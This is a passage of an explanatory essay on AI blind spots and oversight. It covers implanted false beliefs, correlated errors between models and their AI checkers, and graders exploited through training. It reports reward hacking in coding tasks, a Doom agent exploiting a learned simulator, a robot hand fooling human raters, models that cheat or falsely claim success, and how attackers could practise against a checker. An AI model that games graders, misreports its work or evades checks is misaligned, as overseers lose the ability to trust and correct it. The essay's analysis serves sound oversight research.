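Ordinary linear truth probes classified most implanted claims as true, but linear probes trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from facts caught most of the falsehoods, missing the most plausible ones. A model that could read its own internal activity as well as these specialized probes might notice that some of its beliefs were unusual.

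An easier way to find planted claims is to ask the model whether it has any surprising beliefs. This often worked because the invented documents used words like "surprising" far more than ordinary web pages do. Models also mentioned planted claims where they didn't belong. For example, a model taught a false story about a drug for the nerve disease ALS might bring it up when asked for advice on a health policy career. Mixing in web pages and tagging each invented document reduced these stray mentions a lot, but didn't eliminate them.

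### Beliefs that fail to guide later learning

A belief can pass all these tests and still not have the effect it was implanted for. Models that learn to reward hack on coding exercises, earning their reward through a loophole instead of doing the task, can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. Telling the model during the exercises that cheating is acceptable there largely prevents this. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent it by implanting the same idea beforehand, with about 56,000 documents that described cheating as a helpful way to expose flaws in the exercises.

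They succeeded by every measure of belief. The model described reward hacking favourably, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. They then trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass by cheating, and measured how often it did things like blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Its misbehaviour score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs. Models that had never seen the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36 after the same training, so the implanted belief had apparently increased misbehaviour.

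Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because the model already associated cheating with bad character, and the documents had to override that. When they used documents to link cheating with particular ethical opinions, a connection the model had no prior view on, later training did produce those opinions. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) succeeded with documents about a model's own specification, the text that sets out how its developer wants it to behave. Two models with identical later training adopted different values depending on which specification the documents described. So the technique can shape what a model learns later without involving falsehoods.

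O'Brien and colleagues also had trouble with false documents. They rewrote texts on dangerous biology to contain errors and added them to the training data for their filtered models. This often raised the models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that the texts taught the models enough about the subject to guess better, and that thousands of unconnected errors did not form a coherent false belief.

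### Durability, competence and honesty

How long a deliberate blind spot lasts depends on its type and on what the agent encounters. An agent that falsely believes cakes should bake at 450°F will burn them, and the theorems on capable agents imply that it must correct this error to bake well. A false belief should last longest when it is about something the agent can't observe or doesn't need to know, such as whether a server has hidden monitoring. A gap in knowledge lasts until someone fills it or the agent does, which may take seconds with a search engine. Observations can't refute indifference, because it concerns what the agent values, not what is true. But indifference can end if the agent, or a developer who retrains it, changes those values.

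The methods also differ in how much competence the agent loses. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that, until the switch, an agent with the compensating reward pursues its original goal exactly as well as one without it, so ordinary work needn't suffer. Filtering does more harm if users need the subject. Rathi and Radford's filtered models were about a tenth as likely to answer ordinary health questions correctly. That loss would be unacceptable in a general assistant, but a similar loss might be tolerable if the filtered subject were the details of engineering a virus. False beliefs spread into neighbouring subjects in ways that are hard to trace. Models that had learned the wrong law of gravity also changed their estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

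Neither filtering nor indifference requires anyone to say anything false. A filtered model can truthfully tell a user that it doesn't know, if its developer trains it to. Rathi and Radford found that such training worked better on their filtered models than on an unfiltered one. This was surprising because earlier work on toxic text had suggested that a model must know a subject to refuse it properly.

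Implanted beliefs are different because the developer deceives the model, which then misinforms its users without lying to them. A developer may also one day need an AI to believe a promise or a warning, and an AI that knows its developer plants falsehoods in its training data has a reason to doubt both. Disclosing the practice would help, and it may not stop the beliefs from being implanted. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every invented document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. The models could recognise the documents as false when asked, yet training on them still implanted all but the absurd claims. A developer could therefore admit to the practice without saying which claims are false. It is doubtful that this counts as honest if the model can't act on the disclosure.

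### Whether designed blind spots are more predictable

Developers who create a blind spot on purpose know where to look for it. Researchers needed a search program to find KataGo's weakness, but O'Brien and colleagues chose their subject before training began. They also trained an unfiltered model of the same design on the same amount of text, so they could measure what the filter had changed. Such a comparison is rarely available for an accidental blind spot. Removing a subject from the training data also strengthens inability arguments, because if the model then does badly on that subject, ignorance is a much more likely explanation than deliberate underperformance.

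The exact limits of the knowledge gap are less certain. Filtering by a list of suspect words also removes harmless biology, and nobody can say in advance which missing facts a stronger model will reconstruct. Indifference is the most predictable of these methods in theory, because anyone who has the reward formula can work out that the robot will neglect its button, just as a chess programmer can predict the error in zugzwang. But that certainty depends on the formula, so it would not carry over to an agent that had only learned to act indifferent.

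A developer who implants a belief in a model can predict fairly well what the model will say about the claim itself, but much less about what else will change. An Achilles heel in Casper's sense must do little harm in typical situations. The implanted belief about reward hacking failed that condition, and the tests of belief did not reveal this. An overseer who relied on those tests would have expected the documents to make the model safer, and would have discovered the mistake only by testing the model's behaviour again after the next round of training.

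## When blind spots harm oversight and robustness

People can't read everything that AI systems write, so developers increasingly have one AI check another. This helps only if the checker notices the first AI's errors. If both have the same blind spot, the checker will approve the resulting errors, and the overseer will be more confident because two systems agree.

### Errors that two models share

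Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of the faults in some body of work. If their misses are independent, 1% of faults escape both. In general, if each checker misses a share *p* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then

share that both miss = *p*² + *ρ* × *p*(1 − *p*).

With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. The second checker then catches less than half of the faults the first one missed, instead of nine tenths.

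Adding more checkers of the same kind soon stops helping much. For example, suppose 5.3% of all faults lie in a blind spot that every checker shares, and each checker also misses 5% of the other faults at random. Each checker then misses 10% of all faults, and two together miss 5.5%. A third lowers this to about 5.3%, and adding more can't lower it any further. But if the third checker instead missed 20% of faults, independently of the first two, the three together would miss only 1.1%. A less accurate checker can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one if it misses different faults.

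The same formula applies to an AI and its checker. Suppose each would get 10% of the tasks wrong, and the checker misses the AI's error on any task it would have got wrong itself. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the checker approves 55% of the AI's errors, compared with 10% if their errors were uncorrelated.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one set of questions, pairs from a group of 71 models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, pairs from a group of 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

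These percentages can't go into the formula, because they show which wrong answer two models choose, not how often both are wrong. Random choice is also a low standard to beat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two models with nothing in common might still pick the same one.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers both kinds of overlap:

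similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would agree if they answered independently. For two models that are right 90% of the time on four-option questions, it is about 81%, nearly all from questions that both get right. If the models actually agree on 90% of questions, their similarity is about 0.46. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final answer.

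Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model only with models from other developers in its group, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer also make more similar errors, but the size of this effect differed between their two sets of questions. On the first set, a shared developer added 2 percentage points of agreement, and an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added about 5. On the second, a shared developer added about 7 points, and the same increase in accuracy added about 1.

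Mistakes in the answer keys could explain some of the trend, because when a key is wrong, two accurate models would both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and multiple-choice tests are very different from the long tasks that agents now do. The studies are good evidence that a second model isn't an independent check, but they don't provide a correlation that an overseer could use for today's systems.

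Shared errors also distort grading. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a more accurate Llama model as 67% correct. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This method overrated models less accurate than the judge and underrated more accurate ones, since a judge whose own answer is wrong marks the right answer as an error. An AI overseer that is weaker than the model it checks may therefore reject some of the model's correct answers and approve mistakes they share.

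### How training finds a grader's mistakes

A grader's blind spot matters more when a model trains against that grader, because training favours whatever the grader scores highly, even when the score is wrong. Suppose a grader is right about 99.9% of answers but gives the other 0.1%, which are worthless, higher marks than any good answer. If an AI writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest mark, it will keep a worthless answer whenever it has written one.

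| Answers to choose from | Chance that the chosen answer is worthless |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

The grader is equally accurate in every row. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, since it reinforces high-scoring behaviour over a great many attempts.

A learned simulator can be a grader too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. In one, from 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent for the video game Doom, in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player, entirely inside a learned simulator. The simulator combined two neural networks, one trained to compress each picture from the game and the other to predict what would happen next.

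The agent found a way of moving that sometimes stopped the simulated monsters from shooting. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent's movements made it disappear. This doesn't happen in the real game. The simulator's predictions were reliable only in situations like those it had learned from, and the agent had found situations where they were wrong. An agent trained this way can score highly in the simulator and then fail in the game. Ha and Schmidhuber had also given the agent access to the simulator's internal state, which no player of the real game can see, and this made the flaw easier to exploit.

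Reward models can have similar flaws. In another account, a team at OpenAI trained a language model against a reward model that scored how positive a text was, and the language model learned to steer every story towards a wedding party. This was easy to notice, but a flaw that led the model to write convincing yet mistaken research would be much harder to spot.

### Whether robustness keeps up with ability

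*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues against relying on graders to improve as fast as the systems they score and so lose these flaws without special effort. It distinguishes a system's average ability from its robustness, which is how well it performs on the worst inputs an adversary can find.

Besides KataGo's losses, the essay's main evidence came from image classifiers. The best one at the time labelled 91.0% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Another had a mathematical guarantee against tiny changes that covered 77.8% of pictures. When the permitted changes were three times as large, though still invisible to people, the guarantee covered only 54.6%, less than the 62% of unaltered pictures that AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, had labelled correctly. A guarantee sets only a minimum, so the classifier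 may have done better against real attacks, but the gap between average and worst-case performance was large.

Many proposals for making AI safe use helper systems to train or check a main system. The essay argues that these proposals fail if the main system can exploit its helpers. The risk is highest when the main system is rewarded for a helper's approval, because it can then earn reward by exploiting the helper. The risk is lower when the main system only imitates examples, or when the helper only inspects a finished model. The essay's subjective guesses, made in 2023, are a 20% chance that someone will solve robustness before AI transforms society and a 35% chance that nobody ever will.

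Some alignment researchers reply that a safety property has to withstand an adversary only if there is one. A man who wants to lose weight could lower the reading on his bathroom scales by leaning on the sink, but he has no reason to, because he would weigh just as much. Someone paid for every pound the reading dropped would have a reason. On this view, developers should aim for an AI that cares about the result itself. Its idea of the result would not have to be perfect, because the AI would not want to exploit the flaws.

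This is a good reply for an agent that already has the right aims. But it doesn't cover the training that is supposed to produce those aims, because training reinforces high-scoring behaviour whatever the agent wants. The reply also assumes that the agent would recognise a flaw in its idea of the goal. A medical AI that has learned to equate normal test results with health would count a drug that only normalises the results as a cure, and a wide search for treatments might well find such a drug.

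The FAR.AI essay accepts part of the reply. It would count robustness as solved if nobody could exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if people could regularly trick them into slightly worse trades. It also says that a main system with good aims isn't necessarily dangerous if others can exploit it.

Robustness still appears to lag behind ability in 2026, although the evidence is less precise than it was from the old image tests. Dharna and colleagues conclude that large general-purpose models haven't stopped AI systems from exploiting their graders, and can make the exploitation more effective because they contain more information about what a grader rewards. One agent in their collection reached a goal in the game NetHack through a scoring error that earlier agents had never found. In Go, repairs have made attacks harder without ending them. Greater ability has opposing effects,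 because it reduces the number of flaws in a grader but also makes a search more likely to find those that remain.

### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Some developers hope to have AI do most of the research on AI safety, with each generation helping to show that the next one is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no AI tries to sabotage the work. Nobody can safely test a powerful model by deploying it and waiting to see if it causes a disaster, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and people often misjudge what such evidence implies.

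Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems that do research to make some mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, an AI might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. The mistake is easy to correct, but reviewers may not look for it because human colleagues seldom make it.

They also expect training to raise the share of errors that reviewers tend to miss. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, 90 of a kind that reviewers catch nine times in ten and 10 of a kind that they catch one time in ten. Reviewers catch 82 of them. If training removes those 82, 18 remain, nine of each kind, and the same reviewers would catch only half of them. The AI now makes far fewer errors, but a reviewer who still expects to catch 82% of them will trust it too much.

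Something like this happened in a 2017 robotics experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe. People compared short videos of a robot hand and chose the one in which the hand came closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to move in front of the object, where it looked from the camera's angle as if it had a grip. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

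Individually sound studies can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose each of ten studies has a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is about six in a million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and would all clear the model if that theory were false. If the theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten wrongly clear the model is about 10%. Bowkis and colleagues think this problem will be worse when AIs do the research, because copies of one model share their training and a larger body of research makes shared assumptions harder to find.

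Models already misreport their work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. They acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. Nobody has properly tested their central prediction, that reviewers will find AI errors harder to spot than human ones. They suggest a test in which one team hides errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

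AI reviewers can help, but they are not always sceptical enough. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which are no longer leading models. A separate copy of the model reviewed straightforward work reasonably well when told to be critical. On harder tasks, another AI's misleading account of its own work sometimes convinced the reviewer. The reviewer was also much more likely to miss cheating when it hadn't been told to look for it. The writer gave a 70% chance that this kind of behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on similar tasks, but expected it to persist on work that is very hard to check.

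Human reviewers have weaknesses too, and working with AI may make those weaknesses worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on people who supervise automated systems. People who have to approve an agent's actions repeatedly stop paying close attention to them. They also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own opinion. Experienced programmers often assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

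Supervisors can also lose the skills they need. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotating reviewers, and regular practice of the skills that automation replaces. Their recommendations come from a position paper, and some of the studies of AI agents it cites are early, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

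People's habit of accepting a machine's suggestions also makes their errors less independent of the AI's. If a reviewer reads an AI checker's verdict first, the two are more likely to miss the same faults, and the combined miss rate in the earlier example rises from 1% towards 10%. An overseer can reduce this effect by having the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the AI's.

### Who gains from a known blind spot

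An overseer who finds a blind spot in an AI has to assume that an attacker could find it too. How much this matters depends on the kind of blind spot. If a model doesn't know how to make a pathogen, an attacker can't get the instructions from it. An overseer can rely on this kind of ignorance even if everyone knows about it, provided nobody supplies the missing knowledge. But if a model makes a bad decision in some recognisable situation, anyone who can create the situation can cause the error, so the overseer usually gains more by fixing it than by keeping it as a means of control.

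A defender has to worry about every gap in a system, because an attacker needs only one. An overseer has several ways to offset the attacker's advantage.

One advantage an overseer may have is access to the model's internals. A developer can examine a model's internal activity, while someone who uses it through a website sees only its answers. This advantage largely disappears if the developer releases the model for anyone to download. Access can also help an agent exploit another model, as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent showed, so an overseer should keep a checker's internal state hidden from the model it checks.

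Overseers can also return a model to the same starting point and test it thousands of times, while a deployed model that tries to fool a checker may get only one chance. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the overseer has a 50% chance of noticing it and shutting the attacker out. The attacker has only about a 2% chance of ever succeeding. With a private copy of the checker, the attacker could make 500 attempts unseen and would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting an attacker's practice can therefore protect a checker even if its flaws remain.

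Besides limiting practice, secrecy limits what a model can learn about its checks. The FAR.AI essay points out that a model may know only part of what its final inspection involves. But it warns against depending on secrecy, because people have successfully attacked systems they knew little about. Overseers could publish their general methods so that outsiders can look for faults, and keep only the particular test cases secret.

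Varied checkers may be an overseer's most useful advantage, though models from different companies may not be different enough. An overseer can measure how much two checkers' blind spots overlap by planting known faults. If each checker misses 100 of 1,000 planted faults, about 10 should escape both by chance, and 55 would mean a correlation of 0.5. This works only for the kinds of fault that somebody thinks to plant. Variety may also help with training, as Goel and colleagues found that a strong model gained more from training on a weaker model's answers when the two made different errors.

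A mix of people, ordinary software and AI models trained in different ways is less likely to share blind spots than a group of similar models. A checker can help without being good at the whole task. A short program that counts the empty points around each group of stones can't play Go, but it could have flagged that KataGo's ring was about to be captured.
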